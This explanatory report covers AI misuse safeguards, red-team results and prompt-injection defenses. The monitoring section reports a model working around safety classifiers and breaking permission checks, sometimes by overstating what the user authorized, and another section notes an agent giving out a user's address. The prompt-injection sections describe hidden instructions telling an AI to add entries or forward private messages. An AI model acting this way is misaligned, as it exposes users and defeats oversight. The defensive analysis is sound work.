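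One solution is to average over the two orders, which credits the training with 54 points and the filter with 44 of the full 98-point reduction. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is a fair way to split a bill, but it doesn't answer most questions about a real product. A company thinking of dropping the filter to save money needs to know that harm would rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%. For someone deciding whether to publish the weights, the left-hand column matters more, because downloaded weights come without the filter.

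Measuring the share of failures each protection removes avoids the difficulty only if the protections fail independently. I chose numbers for this example in which they do, so the filter catches the same proportion of harmful requests whether or not the model would have refused them. The filter therefore removes 80% of failures and the training removes 90%, whichever order we use. Suppose instead that the filter misses every request that gets past the training, as could happen if both learned from similar data. Harmful requests would then succeed 10% of the time with both protections in place. The filter would still remove 80% of failures on its own, and averaging would still give it 40 points, but removing it from the finished product would not change how often harmful requests succeed.

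System prompts are even harder to fit into this scheme because their effect depends on the model's training. A prompt added before that training may have almost no effect to measure. Anthropic's comparison covers only the reverse order, so its 85% and 91% figures describe what the prompt adds to a model that has already had safety training.

To measure the effect of training in the same way, testers need a version of the model that has had less of it. Anthropic has one, called "helpful-only", and used it in a test where the model runs a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. At the highest difficulty, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage people from voting. The fully trained model refused to take part. On that task, training prevented nearly all the misuse that a prompt or filter might otherwise have had to stop,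 but in conversations about self-harm the trained model still failed 40% of the time without a system prompt.

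## How do outside filters, account monitoring and vetting limit misuse?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Like the later versions, the two share weights and differ only in their safeguards. This is probably the clearest public example of a company relying on outside safeguards to make a model fit for general release.

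### One model with different permissions

Mythos 5.1 is very good at turning software flaws into exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to attack a program. In one test, Anthropic gave it a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defenses removed. It built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 has the same ability, but its filters consistently detect tests like this one and pass the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would, but that is true only as long as the filters work.

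Permissions can also differ by subject. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. A company can also offer a model through a narrow product. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. Most of those customers can't use Mythos directly, but they get some of its benefits through this tool.

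### From probe to fallback

Anthropic screens for harmful cyber use in two stages. First, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A trained classifier, which is a separate language model, then checks only the flagged traffic, which saves money because the probe is cheaper to run. The results from both stages together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

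To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and added variations that resembled the jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) it was most worried about. Automated attackers then generated more attacks for the training data. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because it expects widespread abuse to come from them.

It is also hard to decide what counts as harmful in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, for any user. It won't do this for compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches customers, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The filter therefore also blocks some honest researchers who study compiled programs.

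When the filter blocks a request to Fable, most interfaces send it to a less capable model and tell the user. Anthropic argues that this is a far better experience than a refusal. The fallback also lets the company block more borderline requests before users give up on the product, because a student whose question about cells triggers the filter gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none.

At launch, the filters also covered biology, chemistry and distillation, which here means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Distillation is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because a competitor could release the resulting model without any of the safeguards.

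### Why a good filter still blocks innocent requests

Two numbers describe how well a filter works: recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks. On Anthropic's own set of harmful cybersecurity examples, Fable 5.1's classifiers had essentially perfect recall.

Even with high recall, most of the requests that a filter blocks can be innocent. Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are harmful. A filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would produce these results:

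| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 |

The filter misses only one harmful request, but it blocks about 101 harmless requests for every harmful one. Less than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful. In general:

harmful share of blocked requests = (recall × h) ÷ (recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h))

Here h is the share of all requests that are harmful. When h is tiny, this result depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall. In the example, perfect recall would catch one more harmful request, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would keep about 9,000 harmless ones from being flagged.

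A second stage can help. Suppose a probe forwards 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones to the classifier, which then blocks 99% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. The classifier processes only about 20,000 of the million requests, and the pair blocks about 1,000 harmless requests instead of 10,000. But a harmful request can now be missed at either stage, so overall recall falls to 98%.

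Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions were probably innocent, for the same reason as in the example. The safeguards also affect some users much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Somebody who drafts contracts might never trigger the filter, but Fable initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

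Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only low-risk material and would have to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

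In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing, so users should have far less trouble with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

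The update did little for professional biologists. Anthropic counts a blocked biology request as a false positive only if it falls outside the subjects the classifier is meant to cover. Those subjects include virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same work could help make a vaccine or a weapon. A filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's innocent question about a virus is therefore working as intended.

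### The June 2026 suspension

On Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government responded to a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards by applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said companies would have to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

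The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with other models is a reasonable way to judge what an attacker would have gained.

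On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the suspension. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

Fable came back with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also says that testers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and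 Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic made this repair within weeks by changing a part outside the model, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. However, it lacked another outside safeguard, a working nationality check, so it had to cut off its American users to comply with the order.

The dispute was also hard to settle because the industry had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft standard scores a jailbreak on how much it lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could learn the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the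 first measure.

### What outside testers found

Testers have found Fable's filters hard to defeat. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty for more than 1,000 hours, offering outsiders rewards for finding flaws. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

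Three companies tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions, neither from the clearly harmful half of the set. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

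In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers got an exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allows the requests to Fable 5.1 when each is considered individually. The filters blocked requests that stated the overall goal. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results by themselves, in which case Fable added little.

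These results are encouraging, but a criminal group or an intelligence service could spend far longer than 74 hours, and Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, "though not impossible." The four sessions also show that even a more accurate classifier could miss an attack if each request is acceptable on its own.

### What a whole account reveals

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, which gives it more evidence than any single request provides. The invented filter from earlier flags 1% of harmless requests, so an ordinary user who sends 100 requests a month would collect about one flag, which is almost no evidence of misuse. If false flags were random, such a user would have less than a one in 10 million chance of collecting ten or more. Someone who included 20 harmful requests among their 100 would collect about 20 flags. Even if the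 filter missed half of the harmful requests, the account would reach ten flags more often than not. A company that investigated every account with ten or more flags would therefore find most of these attackers and hardly anyone else.

In practice, false flags are concentrated among certain users. A computer security teacher who asks about sensitive subjects every day could reach ten flags within a week. Counting flags alone would single out people like this along with attackers, so a reviewer needs to look at what the requests would achieve together or know something about the person making them.

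Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists several kinds of misuse that show up only across many requests, including persistent attempts to get past a filter, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Monitoring can also help detect stolen credentials, since the first sign of a theft may be that requests from an account for a company's billing software have started to involve network intrusions.

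Monitoring can also catch a model that gets around safeguards. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broke permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish the user's task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

Monitoring usually detects misuse after the model has answered, so it is less effective against a single dangerous answer than against a project that takes days or weeks. During a longer project, the company can close the account before the attacker finishes.

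### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Verification programs address the security teacher's problem by checking who users are and what they do, then relaxing the filters for them. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. They cover work that the ordinary filters may interrupt, such as analyzing malware. Applicants must describe their security work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. For the Specialized level, Anthropic reviews each organization in depth together with the US government.

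When it vets applicants to the program, Anthropic considers both their honesty and whether a government could compel them to hand over their access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also restricts what approved organizations can do for others, because one vetted company could otherwise pass its access on to thousands of unvetted people. With separate approval, a security firm's staff can use the model on a client's systems and deliver a report, but the client cannot prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves.

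Vetting also makes an account more valuable to steal, because the thief gets its weaker filters too. Members with Defense access must adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the usually long-lived codes that software uses to identify itself, by December 15, 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

A person's account type affects what they can apply for. Anthropic lets API and Enterprise customers apply for any level, while Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans qualify only for Defense. Independent researchers are also limited to Defense, regardless of skill. This probably reduces risk, since organizations are easier to identify and can supervise their staff. But a freelance security researcher faces stricter filters than an employee of a large firm doing the same work.

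A similar program for the life sciences gives approved professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Other developers have comparable tools. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Google, lists user verification and tiered access among the measures its members use or are researching. It notes that companies choose different combinations of measures, and that a model trained to behave better may need fewer access restrictions.

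### Privacy against detection

Account monitoring requires records, which Anthropic did not keep for businesses with zero data retention. Automated filters could still check each request from these businesses as it arrived. Zero data retention protects a bank or hospital if someone breaks into the provider's systems, but it leaves the provider nothing to review later.

Anthropic put detection first in this conflict when it launched Fable 5. It now keeps prompts and answers from what it calls covered models for 30 days by default, then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. This applies even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists all the Fable and Mythos models, including version 5.2 since November 9. The rule didn't affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already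 kept those conversations.

To make the change more acceptable, Anthropic promised not to train models on the business data kept under this rule. By default, its staff cannot read the records. When automated systems flag something, only a small group of approved reviewers can look, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These protections reduce the risk of snooping, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to hold their data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators would not, and withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the policy.

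Anthropic has since loosened the rule for some customers. Eligible organizations can temporarily use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications, while Anthropic introduces the arrangement that lets customers hold the records themselves. Its real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, but for now Anthropic has less data for spotting patterns in their traffic. Anthropic has also loosened its verification program. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organizations with zero data retention as ineligible. The current program normally requires retention but admits organizations that have an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

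The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, the month before Anthropic announced its arrangement for customer-held records.

Customer-held records should preserve much of the benefit of monitoring, because Anthropic's automated systems still analyze the traffic. But the alerts go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs staff to review them. A large bank can probably do this well, and it has a strong incentive to act on a stolen password or a dishonest employee. This offers less protection if the organization itself is behind the misuse, because the alerts would go to the people responsible.

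## What protects users when an AI agent reads untrusted content and acts?

Misuse filters and account checks target users who mean harm. They are little help against prompt injection, because the user is innocent and the malicious instructions come from someone else, through content the agent reads.

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message is a gardening newsletter whose sender has added a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to put "buy tulips" in the reader's calendar. Maria can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the message. If the attack works, the assistant adds a reminder Maria never asked for.

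The tulips were harmless, but an attacker could use the same trick to steal data. In an example from Anthropic, the hidden text is an instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes could work on every agent that summarizes it. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user faces this danger. Agents that use a web browser are at greater risk than most, as Anthropic explained when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Any page, ad or embedded document could contain an instruction, and a browser gives the agent many ways to follow it.

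Security software can't just search for known bad phrases. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that an innocent-looking phrase can do as much damage as a classic software exploit while sharing nothing with known malware.

### Training the model to resist

One defense is trained into the model itself. Anthropic puts prompt injections into simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognizing them and not complying, even when they look official or urgent.

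This seems to work fairly well against existing attacks. Gray Swan runs a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, taken from public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents. It tested Claude models without any protection specific to prompt injection. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

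But nobody designed these attacks for Fable 5.1. Models that competitors targeted directly usually do worse on the benchmark, so Anthropic leaves them out of the comparison. Anthropic also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a real attacker can try something new.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic also runs probes on the content that tools return to its agents, such as emails and web pages, to detect anything resembling an injected instruction before the model acts. In the browser extension, a detection changes how the model behaves, so this safeguard still depends partly on the model.

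How well such a check works depends heavily on its design. Anthropic tested the older Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against a program that combined many known attack techniques. The program succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The extension's original safeguards lowered the success rate only to 7.6%, while an improved version lowered it to 1.4%. The model's weights didn't change, so the whole improvement came from outside the model.

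Another check covers what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Such a classifier might well stop the agent from sending a month of Maria's mail to an unknown address. It would probably allow the calendar entry about tulips, which isn't dangerous even if Maria never wanted it.

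Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, since one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. That is a good reason to have both, though the same attack could still fool both.

### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to test these defenses against adaptive attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. In the coding tests, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. A stronger version was trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

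The results below are from September 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out. All the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned in writing before they acted. "With safeguards" means probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and auto mode in the browser tests. In computer use, the agent operates a screen as a person would.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Scenarios breached, without | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with |
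|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
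| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

A scenario counts as breached if at least one attempt succeeds, so a defense can stop most successful attempts and still protect few scenarios. Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by 77% but prevented a breach in only two of the 38 scenarios.

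If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2.05%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 98%. The earlier attacker should therefore have breached nearly all 40 scenarios even with probes on, but it breached 18. The product must be weak in some situations and strong in others, which the average hides.

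The attempt rate is the better guide when an attacker gets one try at each target, as when someone sends one email to thousands of strangers, and the scenario count is better when the attacker can keep trying the same target. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, and points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Still, one success in eight is far too many for an agent that can change or delete code with nobody watching.

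The probes also helped some models much more than others. They cut successful attempts by about 80% against Opus 5 but only 19% against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted far more attacks on its own, and those that got past it may largely be ones the probes also miss. Fable 5.1 was much easier to attack than Sonnet 5 without probes, but slightly harder with them.

We can learn little about the probes from the computer-use result on Fable 5.1, because only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, leaving the probes almost nothing to prevent. The older Fable 5 is a better test. Probes lowered its share of successful attempts from 2.50% to 1.93%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from six to five. This was a much smaller improvement than in coding.

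The browser results have improved the most. VentureBeat reports that professional testers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, across 129 web environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's first published figures for Opus 5 were 3.7% without auto mode and zero with it, also across 129 scenarios. The September test used 110 environments, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

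Zero breaches in 110 scenarios is very good, but like the perfect score on child safety, it doesn't rule out occasional failures. Anthropic also developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. An attacker who could adapt to Fable 5.1 and auto mode might do better, as the stronger Shade did in coding.

Some of these protections don't come with the model. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products, while the API supplies the model without those safeguards. A company that builds a browser agent on the API therefore has to add its own. Separate tools can help a lot. Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier with a program that audits the agent's behavior, cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Developers use different tests, so we can't use these figures to rank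 one company's agents against another's.

### When one safeguard weakens another

The earlier coding test was meant to measure Fable 5.1 but mostly measured the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's misuse filters triggered the fallback so often that Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid answer. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the other 369, which Fable 5.1 answered itself.

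The same thing happened with the stronger attacker. About 64% of requests went to the older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it, which implies that roughly 89% of the attacks on it worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to stop dangerous users from harming other people, but it also made innocent users easier to attack.

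Fable 5.1 may be somewhat less secure than these zeros suggest. Shade had practiced on earlier Claude models, which probably gave it an advantage against Opus 4.8. The filter also didn't choose requests at random, so the ones it left with Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. But none of Fable 5.1's 369 requests ended in a successful attack, when about 36 should have if it had been as vulnerable as the older model was in the earlier test.

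The browser test shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Without auto mode, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 20 of them after a switch to Opus 4.8, which took over in only 11% of attempts. About one in six attacks on the older model succeeded, compared with less than 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The only attack that got past auto mode in this test was on Fable 5, also after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios.

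Falling back to the older model doesn't always weaken the product. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that went to the older model and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled, which are practically the same rate. The rates differed when attackers had more chance to adapt.

Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. One option is to fall back to a model that resists injection better. Another is to stop the task and tell the user, which is safer but more annoying. For now, the probes partly make up for the weakness because they also protect the fallback model.

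### Asking the user

An agent can also ask for approval before it does something important. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its user, needs separate approval for every purchase, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that Muse can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but has to check with the user before it pays.

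This limits what a hijacked agent can spend if the user reads the request carefully. GeekRadar points out that an order can show the correct price for the wrong shoe size. Deliberate fraud could be harder to spot, and someone who approves a dozen requests a day will probably start to skim them.

Agents can also do harm without spending money. A few days after Muse's launch in September 2026, a user, Matt Robb, let it handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing anybody was coming. Meta was investigating, and it wasn't clear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on approval it already had.

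Muse was reading and acting on a stranger's messages, which is the situation that prompt injection exploits, though there is no sign that the buyer tricked the agent. Even if Robb had approved something earlier, general agreement to sell an item is very different from knowingly giving a stranger a home address. A confirmation protects people best when it appears just before the action and describes exactly what will happen.

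### Narrow permissions

Permissions work even if no one notices the attack. If Maria's assistant can read her calendar but not change it, the newsletter can't get tulips added to it, whatever the model does. Muse users can let the agent read their email without letting it send any. For payments, a separate service handles the card details. One option, through Stripe's Link wallet, creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, so the agent never sees the real card number.

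OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, applies the same idea to most of ChatGPT by blocking many of the routes by which stolen data could leave. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request goes to a site that an attacker controls. The setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits its use of images from the web.

*Lockdown Mode*, an OpenAI help page for users, describes the setting's limits. Hidden instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. Data could also leak through connected apps or an undiscovered technique. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

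A business can also put its own software between the model and its records. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system in which the model can only propose actions from a list of those the current user may take, using a fixed format. Software checks each proposal and asks for clarification or approval where necessary. The company's existing application then carries it out.

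In 25 trials, this system completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With some of the safety layers turned off, it completed only 17. The extra checks made the agent more useful because they showed the model what was wrong with a request, so it could correct the mistake instead of guessing.

The application's ordinary permission checks caught most of the unsafe actions even without the new system, but they missed two changes to the wrong record because the user had permission to make such changes and the requests were in the right format. Prompt injection can exploit the same gap. If Maria's assistant has permission to send email, a message that an attacker tricks it into sending looks the same to the mail server as any other message from Maria. The 25 trials are a small sample, and they tested only the model's own mistakes, not deliberate attacks.

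### Keeping reading apart from acting

With narrow permissions, one model still both reads the newsletter and decides what to do next. A more thorough design gives these jobs to separate models. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to put the appointment from her dentist's latest email in her calendar. One model sees only her request and plans to find the email, get the date and time, and create one entry. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can return only a date and a time. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a date and a time, then creates the entry.

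A hidden line about tulips can't do much here, because the second model has no way to pass it on. Somebody pretending to be the dentist could still supply a false date, so the design limits the damage but doesn't make the email trustworthy. The design also works badly when the email is supposed to determine what happens next. If Maria says "do whatever my boss asks in this message," no one can write the plan before reading the message.

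Labels are a weaker way to separate the user's messages from other text. The blog post *Where the check lives* (2026) describes how a test version of Claude Code marks messages as coming from the user or from another Claude session. The labels may help, but they are more text for the model to read, and no software enforces them. Other parts of Claude Code, such as permission prompts and auto mode, do block actions.

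The same post reports results from CapScope, a test system built at Peking University. Of 75 injected attacks, 46 succeeded when the agent had a conventional list of forbidden actions, but only three did when software outside the model's context issued the permissions. The safer version took an average of 316 seconds instead of 145. That may be acceptable for an agent that works overnight, but it would frustrate most people waiting for an answer.

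### Who sets the limits

At work, an administrator can decide what an agent may do and stop employees from changing those settings. On a consumer plan, the user usually makes these decisions alone, within the provider's built-in limits.

One example is OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write custom rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. In one of the company's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought has gotten cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves.

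Users can also supervise Muse by looking through a log of its actions and permissions, watching the browser while it works, taking control, or stopping the task. All this takes some effort, and much of it helps only if the user happens to be looking. By contrast, Meta applies the rule about purchases to everyone, and users don't have to set anything up.

Privacy campaigners have criticized how much companies leave to the individual. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before consequential actions, but Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that the company still left users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to share. OpenAI says some people may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to choose, and it labels certain features "Elevated Risk" to help them. The criticism seems fair for prompt injection,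 because users can't see the hidden text and few know how often attacks succeed.

Businesses can also end up with settings that nobody actively chose. Dots became available in eligible Enterprise workspaces on November 18, 2026, unless an administrator opted out. They reached individual Plus subscribers two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* lists the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans among those included, so people can use it without paying, but they have to know that it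 exists and turn it on. In late October, OpenAI's help page did not mention dots, although it listed the older agent mode among the features that Lockdown Mode disables.

Lockdown Mode is stricter in one respect on personal accounts, where it blocks live access to outside services, and stops apps from making changes, wherever these would conflict with its protections. In a workspace with an administrator, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, because some of the organization's work may depend on them. The administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against any action whose results an attacker might be able to see, even in a trusted app. Users' protection therefore depends partly on the administrator, who can keep useful tools running safely but can also, through carelessness, leave a route open for stolen data.

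Consumers can also turn the protection off more easily. Someone with a personal account can disable Lockdown Mode for a single chat, perhaps because a website won't load, and the agent may read a malicious page in that chat. An employee with an administrator-assigned Lockdown Mode role can't do this. Before the employee can use a blocked feature, a workspace owner has to remove them from that role, even if another of their roles would allow the feature.

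## What do workplace identity, data loss and audit controls add?

People who use an AI assistant at work usually depend on settings that an administrator chose. Besides limiting what agents may do, the administrator controls who can log in, which files the assistant can search, and what records the company keeps. Companies developed most of these controls before AI assistants existed, for email, shared drives and human employees, and now apply them to software that can search thousands of files to answer one question.

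Suppose Priya works at a financial advice firm with 400 employees, and she asks the firm's AI assistant to summarize a contract with a client, Mr. Novak. The contract contains his address, his bank details and a note about his health, which affects his insurance.

### The administrator's controls

With single sign-on, Priya logs in to one identity service, and that service confirms to the assistant who she is. She has no separate password for the assistant, so she can't choose a weak one or forget to change it. Her employer can also require a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, for every application at once. But a thief who takes over her main login gets into everything it opens.

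The identity service also helps when employees leave. When the personnel department records Priya's last day, software can disable her login and close her account in each connected application. Otherwise somebody has to remember every tool she used. Automatic removal can still miss access that doesn't depend on her login, such as an API key she created for a script.

Role permissions determine which features and records each group of employees can use. An adviser might have access to client contracts, while a receptionist sees only the appointment calendar. Workplace assistants generally search with the permissions of the person asking, and an administrator can narrow the search further by limiting the connected data sources. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes one such limit, which blocks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant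 built into Microsoft's office software, from whole sites of shared documents.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data and blocks or records its movement. It may look for a pattern, such as a bank account number, or for a label on a file. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a rule that keeps Copilot from processing any email, Office document or PDF labeled Confidential. To test this, Office365ITPros sent a labeled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

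Permissions, source limits and DLP together determine what the assistant has to work with:

files the assistant can use = files the employee can open, in connected sources, minus files with a blocked label

Audit logs and retention settings matter mostly after something has gone wrong. An audit log records who did what and when, and may include the text of the conversation, depending on the product. Retention settings determine how long the company keeps conversations and logs. In choosing them, the company faces the same conflict between privacy and detection that AI providers face.

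| Control | Prevents | Only records | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Logins by people without a valid company identity | When and from where people log in | Misuse by someone who has logged in properly |
| Removal of leavers | Access by former staff | When each account closed | Copies they made before leaving |
| Role permissions | Access to records outside a person's job | Refused attempts, if logging is on | Mistakes with records the person may use |
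| Limits on data sources | Searches of sensitive collections | Usually nothing | Text that employees paste in themselves |
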